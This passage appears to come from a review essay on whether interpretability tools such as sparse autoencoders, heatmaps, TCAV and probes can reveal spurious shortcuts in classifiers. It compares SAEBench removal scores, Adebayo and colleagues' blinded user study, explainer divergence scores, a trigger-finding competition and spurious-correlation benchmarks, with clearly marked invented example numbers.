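All three accuracies come from balanced data. The unbiased accuracy is that of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means switching off the features did not help, and a score of 1 means it recovered all the accuracy lost to the bias.

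Here is an example with invented numbers. A biased classifier gets 60% of professions right, and an unbiased one gets 95%. After the program switches off 20 features, the biased classifier gets 74%. The score is

(74 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 0.40

For comparison, the real figures for SHIFT without retraining give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

### Finding, isolating and removing the cue

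A single score can hide what went wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two SAEs both score 0.40 in the example above:

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Profession accuracy after switching off 20 features | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy on biographies that fit the pattern | 74% | 94% |
| Accuracy on biographies that do not | 74% | 54% |

With SAE A, the classifier no longer favours either kind of biography, so the program removed the gender cue. It did not isolate the cue, because the features that carried gender also carried information about professions, which the classifier has lost. With SAE B, the classifier still relies on gender. The program may have missed the right features, or gender may be spread over more than 20 features.

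Some of the information about gender may not be in the features. An SAE reproduces a model's activations imperfectly, and SAEBench adds the missing part back after switching features off, so the classifier can still use any gender information in that part.

Reporting the agreement with gender alongside the score, as Marks and colleagues did for SHIFT, would distinguish SAE A from SAE B. But the scoring program is given gender labels, so even then a high score is no evidence that an SAE would reveal an unknown shortcut.

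SHIFT comes closer to testing discovery. Marks and colleagues say that it does not require knowing the unintended cue in advance, and the person reading the features indeed needs to know only the task. But Marks and colleagues read the features themselves after building the dataset around gender, so they may have recognised gender-related features more readily than someone who did not know what to expect.

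### How scores vary with size and training

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports removal scores for a widely used SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The average was 0.174 with 10 features switched off and 0.351 with 500. These scores are far below SHIFT's 0.86, but the program's choice of features may not be the cause. Karvonen and colleagues found that the features it chose matched the target concepts well, as judged by both people and a language model. The two tests also differ in the language model, the tasks and the number of layers the SAEs cover.

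Larger SAEs often isolate gender less well than smaller ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. For most designs, the score fell as the number of features grew. The researchers suggest that features split in larger SAEs. A small SAE might have one feature for women, where a large one has separate features for "she", for female first names and for "née". Switching off 20 features then removes less of the concept. But the scores of most designs also fell when the program switched off more features, so the fixed number of 20 does not fully explain the decline.

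Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size and had the highest scores on Gemma. The oldest design, the ReLU SAE, also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 features, though its scores were the lowest. Matryoshka SAEs had no such advantage on Pythia-160M, a smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues think small models may represent professions and gender less clearly.

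Changing how an SAE is trained can also help in some cases. An SAE has one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for writing it back into the activations. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) force the two sets to point in compatible directions. With 65,000 features, this consistently raised the removal score on Pythia-160M. On Gemma, ordinary training was slightly better when up to about 110 features were active at a time, and aligned training was better above that. The Gemma result conflicts with Brzozowski and Chung's suggestion that the method helps more when an SAE has to be more selective, since an SAE with more active features is less selective.

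Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) identify another obstacle in *AbsTopK*. Ordinary SAE features can't have negative values, so they have to split a contrast such as male and female between two features. Their design allows negative values, and in one example a single feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A feature like this could make gender easier to switch off if it encodes nothing else.

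### An audit of the score

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, recommends not using the removal score at all, partly because it is noisy. Chanin scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds. The results varied so much that two SAEs, each scored once, would have to differ by about 0.03 to be reliably told apart with 10 features switched off, and by about 0.09 with 500. Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and with 10 features switched off, a different variant scored highest each time.

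The score can also get worse as training improves an SAE. Chanin followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. The scores declined during training when 500 features were switched off, and declined for two of the four when 10 were switched off.

The strongest evidence comes from artificial data, where the right features are known exactly. Chanin used activations generated from 16,384 features and trained 35 SAEs with room for 4,096 each. For comparison, Chanin constructed a perfect SAE containing the first 4,096 of the true features. With 10 features switched off, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Among the trained SAEs, the rank correlation between the score and how closely their features matched the true ones was as follows:

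| Features switched off | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

Switching off a fixed number of features may be part of the reason. If a perfect SAE represents the cue with a single feature, switching off 10 removes nine others, some of which the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the cue over several features loses fewer unrelated ones. This would also explain why the correlation becomes negative as more features are switched off, though the experiment does not establish the cause.

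The audit casts doubt on conclusions about which SAE size or design isolates gender best. The Matryoshka SAEs' lead on Gemma may be larger than the noise, but a higher score does not necessarily mean better isolation. SHIFT's result is more reliable because it is based on the classifier's accuracy on balanced data and doesn't depend on whether the score ranks SAEs correctly.

### Using features as detectors

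If SAE features isolate concepts, they should make good detectors of those concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence entails another. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on activations from Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used SAE features, and others used the raw activations with standard methods such as logistic regression.

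The probe for each dataset was the one that did best on validation data, chosen first from the standard methods alone and then from those methods plus SAE probes. An SAE probe won on only 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test result. Adding them also didn't help on average when there were few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test inputs differed from the training inputs, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

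An SAE feature for mentions of living rooms detected the English phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On a French translation of the text, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase. Switching off this feature to remove the concept would therefore leave the French version in place. A feature for women could have similar gaps, so switching it off might not fully remove a gender shortcut.

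Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something close to SHIFT on three datasets where the probes transferred badly. They asked o1, a language model, to rank eight features by relevance to the task, then discarded the least relevant. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but all eight seemed necessary on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the changed inputs, so reliance on irrelevant features was probably not the main problem.

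### An artifact that nobody was looking for

The same project did find a natural artifact by reading SAE features. In one of its datasets, the task is to tell human texts from GPT-3.5 texts. A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers checked the data and found that the GPT-3.5 texts were more likely to end in a period and the human texts in a space. A probe could therefore do well without learning anything about writing style.

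Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that the SAE had not been necessary to find the cue. They ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. But by then they knew what to look for, and someone reading the same results without that knowledge might not have suspected the final period.

SAE features also revealed errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature responded to ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Here too, logistic regression flagged many of the same sentences. The SAE feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences whose labels the vote rejected, but its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have been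 less accurate on the others.

A useful feature also needs a correct description. Another feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A SHIFT user who trusted this description would switch off a feature that the task needs.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these mixed results form a pattern. SAEs do badly when a researcher names a concept in advance and wants to detect it or make a model express it. They do better when the researcher wants a list of concepts that meet some condition, such as predicting which headlines get more clicks. These concepts may be familiar, and are "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher could not have said beforehand that they were the answer.

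It makes sense that SAEs struggle with detection, because their features are computed from the model's activations and can't contain information that the activations lack. A probe trained directly on the activations can also use whatever information the SAE loses. But the probe needs labels for the concept, while an SAE provides thousands of candidate features without any labels.

By this distinction, the removal score tests SAEs on the kind of task that suits them least, because the program receives gender as an input. The final period is an example of the other kind. SHIFT combines both kinds, since it lists candidate features without gender as an input and then acts on the ones a person rejects.

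SAEs could still help discover shortcuts despite poor detection results, but this argument does not show that they are the best way to do so. *UNMASK* also starts without a named cue and gets its candidates by having GPT-4o read training examples. A fair comparison would give both methods the same classifier and count how many of their suggested cues change its output when edited. It would also measure the time people spend on false leads, which could be considerable when an SAE has 65,000 features.

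## Do the tools work when the user does not know the artifact?

In the best-known test of this question, the tools usually did not work. Researchers gave people a faulty model and an interpretability tool without mentioning possible artifacts, and no tool led a majority to reject the model. Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of the main measures treats a cue the user doesn't know about as if it were missing from the images. Some later tests with experts and AI agents had better results, but the participants knew there was something to find.

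### Models that certainly use the cue

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. Could an interpretability tool reveal the problem?

To find out, they trained networks on three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they tied a cue to a single class, such as pre-puberty in the hand X-rays. They used three cues:

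- a hospital tag with the letters "MGH"
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blurred background

They call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur non-visible, although a person can see the blur if they know to look for it.

They confirmed each model's reliance with a counterfactual edit. For a cue tied to class j, they took images that had no cue and that the model assigned to some other class, then added the cue:

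spurious score = P(model predicts j with the cue | model predicted another class without it)

If 90 of 100 such images switch to class j, the score is 0.90. A model that scores above 0.85 counts as relying on the cue. A normal model must score below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

These cut-offs give a clear ground truth, but they select models with an extreme shortcut. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' film reviews, even the most misleading rating changed the predicted label only 38% of the time. A tool that fails on these models would probably do no better on a natural artifact as weak as the one in those reviews.

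### Reading the heatmap scores

Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of heatmaps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from their 2020 study. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the scores of the plain gradient on hand X-rays, where the cue was the tag:

| Measure | Heatmap | Compared with | Good result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
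| Known cue | Shortcut model, image with tag | Ideal map showing only the tag | High | 0.65 |
| Unknown cue ("cause for concern") | Shortcut model, image without tag | Normal model, same image | Low | 0.37 |
| False alarm | Normal model, image with tag | Shortcut model, same image | Low | 0.51 |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal model, image with tag | Ideal map showing only the tag | Low | 0.56 |

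The 0.65 means the gradient highlights the tag moderately well when the model uses it. The 0.51 means a normal model's heatmap for a tagged X-ray looks moderately like the shortcut model's, so a user could wrongly conclude that the normal model relies on the tag too.

The 0.37 is harder to interpret. The measure simulates a user who sees only X-rays without the tag. If the two models' heatmaps looked alike, nothing would alert this user to the shortcut. But 0.37 is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the heatmaps look rather different. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the tools do not reveal an unknown tag. They may be right, since a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the X-ray, but the score is not evidence for their conclusion.

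They also note that the false-alarm scores are mostly higher than the unknown-cue scores, and infer that the tools are more likely to raise false alarms than to warn of a real fault. This doesn't follow either, because a low unknown-cue score means that the heatmaps differ, and a warning would require them to differ.

The first and last rows of the table are a better test because both compare a heatmap with the same ideal map. In each cell below, the first number is for the shortcut model and the second is for the normal model.

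| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

A reliable tool would produce a high first number and a low second one. On hand X-rays, the two numbers differ by 0.09 to 0.21. On dog images, the difference is close to zero, and the plain gradient's heatmap looks more like the ideal map when the model ignores the tag than when the model uses it. This is consistent with the watermark experiment, in which the tools assigned importance to conspicuous features regardless of what the model had learned. SSIM may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because two heatmaps that are dark over most of the image will match in those areas.

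With the blurred background, the known-cue scores were only 0.13 to 0.35, so the heatmaps largely missed the cue even in images that had it. The blur result is less certain than the tag result because an appendix table lists much higher scores on hand X-rays (0.49 to 0.92) for what seems to be the same comparison under another name.

### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues tested the concept method TCAV using two kinds of concept, the parts of the hand that radiologists inspect to judge age, such as the finger joints and wrist, and the cues themselves. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on blur. It did not detect reliance on the cues in normal models, so it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

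A statistical test that left out the cue and compared only the TCAV scores for parts of the hand found no difference between shortcut models and normal ones. So TCAV did not reveal the cue when nobody tested for it, but the lists of scores were short, so the test is only weak evidence that the scores are the same for both kinds of model.

A method that proposes its own concepts might help. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and tests groups of similar segments as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether ACE's segmentation step would separate the cue from the rest of the image. It separated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

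Training-example ranking responded to all three cues, including the blur. When the test image contained the cue, more of the highest-ranked training images also contained it for a shortcut model than for a normal one. But the user still has to pick a test image that contains the cue.

A common check on these rankings can make a shortcut model look better. The check counts how many of the top training examples belong to the same class as the test image. All the tagged training X-rays show pre-pubertal hands, so a ranking full of them easily passes the check when the test image is a tagged X-ray of that class. Adebayo and colleagues found that the share of matching classes rose in the shortcut models, and they warn that this could give false confidence. To make the calculation manageable, they ranked examples for a simpler linear model trained to imitate each network, so the results depend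 on how well the linear model matches the network.

### Ratings from 200 people

The blinded test used the dog classifier. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They told one group about possible artifacts and told the other nothing. Participants saw the model's predictions with the output of one tool, or the predictions alone, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. These were the median ratings:

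| Tool | Not told: normal model | Not told: shortcut model | Told: normal model | Told: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only informed participants who used TCAV gave the shortcut model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools works for blinded users and that only TCAV helps informed users.

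On a milder reading of the medians, SmoothGrad and TCAV seem to have raised some doubt about the shortcut model even among blinded participants. With either tool, they rated it one point lower than the normal model, but they gave both models the same rating when they had only the predictions. Telling people about possible artifacts did not widen the gap for either tool. With TCAV, it lowered the ratings of both models by a point, which moved the shortcut model from undecided to rejected. Informed participants may simply have become more suspicious in general, but medians of whole-number ratings are too coarse to settle this.

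Participants who gave a rating of 3 or 4 when asked about recommending the model may also have noticed the cue. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking people which features the model relies on would be a more direct test.

### An unknown cue may still be in the images

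The unknown-cue measure assumes that none of the images the user examines contain the cue, which is a stricter condition than in many real audits. Developers usually test a model on data from the same source as its training data, so an artifact that is common in one will often be common in the other. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not need to know about the source tag on the horse pictures in advance, because it appeared on about a fifth of them and their heatmaps highlighted it.

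If a share q of the images contains the cue and a user looks at n random ones, then

P(at least one image contains the cue) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Ten images give an 89% chance when q = 0.2, but only about 10% when q = 0.01. At q = 0.01, the user would need about 230 images for a 90% chance. The assumption is therefore much too pessimistic for a common cue, but reasonable for a rare one or for an audit that uses cleaner data than the training set.

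A heatmap is the same whether or not the viewer knows about the cue. If the audit images include tagged X-rays, the known-cue and false-alarm scores therefore also apply to the heatmaps a blinded user sees. For a visible cue, that user's main problem may be telling a real shortcut from a false alarm. For blur, a heatmap would be little help even if every image were blurred.

The measure has a second weakness, which is that it lacks a baseline. Two networks can produce different heatmaps simply because they started from different random weights. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained the same kind of network twice on chest X-rays without planting any cue, and compared the heatmaps with SSIM:

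| Method | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.176 | 0.270 |
| XRAI (scores whole regions) | 0.643 | 0.836 |

The plain gradient and integrated gradients also scored below 0.5 on both tasks. In eye images, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023) found median correlations between 0 and 0.25 for two network designs trained on different parts of the same dataset. Two other designs gave more consistent heatmaps.

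SmoothGrad's unknown-cue scores for the tag were between 0.33 and 0.41, higher than Arun and colleagues' scores for pairs of ordinary models. The two studies used different images and networks, so their scores are not directly comparable, but they show that a score such as 0.37 could reflect a shortcut or ordinary variation between training runs. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models for each condition, so they could have measured this variation by comparing normal models with one another.

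### Letting a classifier look for the difference

A reply came later the same year. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that SSIM can miss differences that matter. Instead of measuring how similar two heatmaps look, they trained a classifier to tell which kind of model produced a given output:

1. For each cue, train 100 image networks that rely on it and 100 that do not, each from different starting weights.
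2. Run an interpretability tool on 70 networks of each kind, and label every output by the kind of network it came from.
3. Train a classifier to predict this label from the tool's output.
4. Test the classifier on outputs from the remaining 60 networks, using new images.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

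loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If both kinds of network produced the same distribution of heatmaps, D would be 0 and the label would be as uncertain as a coin toss, or one bit. If the two distributions never overlapped, D would be 1 and the loss 0. The real classifiers were not good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

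Accuracy has a clear zero point. In a trial with simulated tools, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, close to the 1.000 of a perfect heatmap. The classifier's accuracy on the noise was 0.512, about what guessing would give, because the noise contained no useful information. Accuracy also allows comparisons between heatmaps, concepts and training examples, which Adebayo and colleagues had measured on different scales.

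The main experiments used two sets of simple artificial images, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional scenes. The cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. In each cell below, the first score covers all images, and the second covers the hardest group, images that have no cue and belong to a class the cue was never tied to.

| Images and cue | Integrated gradients | Training-example ranking | Concept method |
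|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, square | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.58 |
| Flat, stripe | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.60 |
| Flat, noise | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| 3D, square | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| 3D, stripe | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.64 |
| 3D, noise | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

On the three-dimensional scenes, the classifier could recognise a shortcut model almost perfectly from a heatmap of an image unrelated to the cue. The same heatmaps had SSIM scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the unknown-cue measure, which Adebayo and colleagues would read as high similarity. So two heatmaps can score as similar on SSIM and still contain enough information to tell the models apart.

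The paper's claim that every tool beat guessing on every group of images is slightly too strong. With the square in three-dimensional scenes, the concept method scored 0.532 on cue-free images of the class tied to the cue, with an error margin of up to 0.04.

### What the classifier has that a person lacks

Nobody described the cue to the classifier, but it was trained on the outputs of 140 correctly labeled networks. To repeat this on a real model, an auditor would have to train many similar networks with and without a cue they already suspected, and an auditor who suspects a cue could edit it instead.

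Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often cannot see the information the classifier uses. They found no obvious sign of a shortcut in the heatmaps of unrelated three-dimensional scenes, and they cannot clearly explain why the concept method's output should differ on unrelated images. Even a correct verdict would only indicate that the model resembles others trained with that cue, without revealing the cue to a person.

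The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people can find a shortcut, and Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the tool's output contains any trace of one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the first usefulness and the second faithfulness. They recommend testing usefulness by giving data scientists several models and scoring them on whether they can pick out the ones with a shortcut.

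The classifier could still become a practical tool if it transferred between cues. Researchers could train it on models that rely on tags, stripes and squares, then test it on models that rely on a very different cue, such as blur. If it still recognised them, an auditor could use it to flag models that rely on an unknown cue, then search for that cue. The published scores come from separate experiments for each cue, so they do not measure transfer.

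### Do other blinded studies agree?

Few studies have repeated the comparison between informed and blinded users, and the related studies differ in how much they tell the searcher.

Sixt and colleagues gave 240 people one of three kinds of explanation for a network that distinguished two abstract animals made of blocks. The correct feature was leg position, but the network also relied on colour and, to a lesser extent, on block shape. The simplest explanation was a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's output, which requires no access to its internals. Participants did worse with automatically discovered concepts than with this grid. They did about as well overall with counterfactual images, which show how an animal would have to change to alter the prediction, and these images helped with some features. Participants rated the relevance of each feature on a list, so they did not have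 to come up with colour as a possible feature themselves.

Even with such a list, many people miss the relevant features. *Two4Two* (2021) reports an earlier test using the same kind of animals, with 30 participants and a simple example-based explanation. In that test, 43% found the colour cue and 47% found one based on rotation. The network did not use two other features, which 10% and 17% of participants failed to reject as irrelevant.

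A study of clinicians supports the pessimistic view. In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023), 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of an AI model, and half also saw heatmaps. Some models were deliberately biased, for example by giving a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from about 73%, and the heatmaps did not help them recover the lost accuracy, although some clearly highlighted bones instead of lungs. To understand such a heatmap, a clinician would have to realise that bone density indicates age. But the clinicians' task was to diagnose patients, so some may have noticed the odd highlights without changing their diagnosis.

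Poor explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a work on explaining vision models, reports experiments in which 1,150 participants had to predict a classifier's decisions. Uninformative explanations made them worse at this than no explanation at all.

Experts who know that a fault exists can do much better. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe a contest to find four secret triggers in an image network. Each trigger was an ordinary object that made the network give a particular wrong answer, such as a spoon that led to "lawn mower". The contestants could use any method:

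| Entry | Triggers found |
|---|---|
| TextCAVs (Nicolson) | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and colleagues) | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD (Moore and colleagues) | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE (Nguyen) | 1 of 4 |

The triggers changed the answer only 17.6% to 40% of the time, so the successes were not due to an overwhelming cue. Both winning methods compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs, a variant of TCAV that starts from words instead of example images, ranked concepts by how much more they affected the faulty network than an ordinary ImageNet network. An auditor may not have a clean model, because nobody can deliberately remove an unknown artifact from the training data. A model trained on another hospital's data might work if those images don't share the artifact.

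The contest also supports the distinction between visible and less visible cues. Casper and colleagues report that tools had helped people identify every trigger that was an object or a pasted patch, but style triggers, such as a jellybean texture over the whole image, remained hard to find. A style, like blur, has no single location for a heatmap to highlight.

More recent work replaces the human searcher with an AI agent. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 object detectors that give lower scores when a certain attribute is missing, such as a beach behind a bird. The researchers told the agent which object each detector detected, but not which attribute it relied on. The agent generated and edited images, recorded the detector's scores and proposed an explanation. It then tested the explanation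 on new images with and without the proposed attribute, and started again if the scores did not fit.

This last step helped. When the detectors relied strongly on the attribute, a language model compared the descriptions with the right answer and chose the agent's over those of simpler methods 59% to 62% of the time. In a small additional test on detectors that required two attributes at once, the agent identified both in four of five detectors, while a version without the self-check did so in none. When either attribute was enough, the agent found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

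The agent also did worse on cues that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suggest that prior associations in its underlying language model limit the hypotheses it considers. All 130 detectors had a planted cue, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report a cue in a detector that has none.

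## Does success on known problems predict success on unknown ones?

Success on known problems is only weak evidence of success on unknown ones. Researchers tend to document the artifacts that are easiest to see and name, so a tool can do well on those and still miss most of the others. Failure on a known artifact is usually more informative, although a badly built test model can make a good tool fail.

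### What the inference assumes

Suppose a tool finds the water in Waterbirds, and a developer concludes that it would also find a hidden problem in a skin cancer classifier. This conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The unknown problem resembles the known one in the ways that matter to the tool. Water is visible, fills one part of the picture and has a common name. A problem in the skin cancer classifier may have none of these properties.
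2. Nobody adjusted the tool until it worked on the known case. Vitry and colleagues, for example, tuned their method on Waterbirds and got much weaker results on CelebA.
3. The person using the tool had no hints. In the blinded study by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV led people to reject a faulty model only if they already knew about possible artifacts.

Researchers can address the second and third premises by setting some known artifacts aside until the tool is finished and by keeping users blinded. The first premise is harder to check because researchers can't compare known artifacts with ones nobody has found.

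### Why the known artifacts may be the easy ones

Known artifacts are the ones somebody noticed, so they tend to be simple, visible and easy to name. Most tools also handle such cues best. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 50 easy artifacts and 50 hard ones, and a tool finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Researchers have documented 40 of the easy ones but only 5 of the hard ones. If the tool's rates are the same for documented and undocumented artifacts, it would find about 81% of the documented ones but only about 25% of the rest.

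| | Easy | Hard | Share the tool finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | 40 | 5 | 81% |
| Undocumented | 10 | 45 | 25% |

The tool would score 81% in a test on all the documented artifacts, more than three times its success rate on the rest.

The real proportions are unknown, but researchers often test their tools on cues that people can identify. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) notes that most research on finding spurious cues after training uses datasets with such features, such as CelebA. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests its tool on seven ImageNet classes with artifacts that others had already reported, such as graffiti on freight cars. For each class, the researchers looked for the known cue in the tool's output on an image that contained it. They then switched off the feature they had found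 and checked that the model relied on the cue less. This is good confirmation that the tool had found the cue, but the researchers knew in advance what to look for.

Even a method that needs no labels can be judged against artifacts that are already documented. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents an automatic way to discover such artifacts in an image model. Its two examples are graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, and it cites their agreement with earlier findings as evidence that the method works. This agreement suggests that the method's reports are accurate, but not that it would find an undocumented artifact.

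### A cue that nobody can see

Traces left by cameras and image files are a good candidate for the harder kind of artifact. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, networks such as CLIP that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They trained a linear classifier to tell from these numbers which of nine manufacturers made the camera. To keep the classifier from using the subject of the photograph, they masked the central 95% of each image. No photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained on captioned images, and more than 30% with some of them.

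An encoder can carry this information without relying on it. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, therefore measured its effect on what the encoder recognises. They classified each test image by finding the most similar training images, under two conditions. In one, the training images of the correct class had the same JPEG compression as the test image and all the others had a different one. In the other, they reversed this. The score is the difference in accuracy:

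distraction = |accuracy when the correct class shares the compression − accuracy when the wrong classes share it|

They also varied the strength of the planted cue by assigning one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and using it for a share *p* of the class's training images. The rest got random settings. As *p* rose, the distraction score rose and the models became better at recognising traces that nobody had tied to the class, such as those of resizing and the make of the camera. When *p* was 100%, the model's representation separated images from two different classes by compression and mixed the classes almost completely.

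With ordinary training data, the effect is much smaller. Models trained on artificially generated pictures of the ImageNet classes had distraction scores of 2.0 points for compression and 6.1 for resizing. Stojnić and colleagues describe these as comparable to the scores after normal ImageNet training. But natural correlations seem to contribute. In a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. When the researchers picked training images that weakened such links, the distraction scores tended to fall.

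Most of the tools in earlier sections would struggle to detect compression. Heatmaps would probably miss it, as they missed blur, and a captioning program is unlikely to mention it. Ramos and colleagues found the traces by training classifiers on camera data, so they had to think of cameras first. Compression would make a useful harder test for interpretability tools because researchers can set its strength without changing the subject of the picture.

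### What failure on an easy test shows

The usual reply to the selection objection is that easy tests can still rule tools out, because a tool that misses a simple, visible cue is unlikely to find a subtle one. *Pando*, a 2026 test of interpretability tools on language models, argues that if current methods struggle on its simplified models, they are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model.

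The argument holds only if the test is easier in every way that affects the tool. Integrated gradients, for example, did worse on one of Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks than on a trained one. Training a known behaviour into a model can also damage the model, and there is some evidence that this makes at least one tool less effective.

### How far benchmarks disagree

Success on one known artifact may not even predict success on another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) studied methods for stopping models from relying on shortcuts. In published results for 22 methods, the best on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, and scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Results can also differ within a benchmark. On Waterbirds, the method DFR scored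 highest in the published results, but LISA scored highest in the paper's own runs.

To work out which benchmarks ought to agree, they measured how much the cue adds to the difficulty of each task. They trained one model normally and another with extra weight on the rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land. They then compared how well the two models predict the labels in the worst group:

K = log [ P(labels in the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels in the worst group | normal model) ]

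A high K means that the normal model performs much worse because it relies on the cue. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. Bell and colleagues argue that valid benchmarks with similar values of K should rank methods similarly, and they conclude by this standard that MultiNLI is not a valid benchmark for mitigation methods. This conclusion is doubtful because K depends on the model. They used BERT for text and ResNet-50 for images, and they acknowledge that K values from the two models cannot be compared. Yet most of the benchmarks they compared with MultiNLI contain images.

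They advise finding the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own dataset and using the method that did best on it. This rule gave or tied for the best result on five of eight datasets. Averaged over all eight, however, accuracy in the worst group was 71.8% with this rule and 72.3% with the method that had the best average over all the valid benchmarks. The difference comes from one bad choice on a dataset of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, where the rule led to 72.3% instead of 80.0%.

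Nobody can use K to find the benchmark that most resembles an undiscovered artifact, because computing K requires labels that show which images contain the cue. Mitigation also differs from detection, so two tools could agree about what a model relies on even if mitigation methods work unevenly. But many tests of interpretability tools use these same few datasets, so good results on Waterbirds alone should be treated as weak evidence.

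### Rules trained into language models

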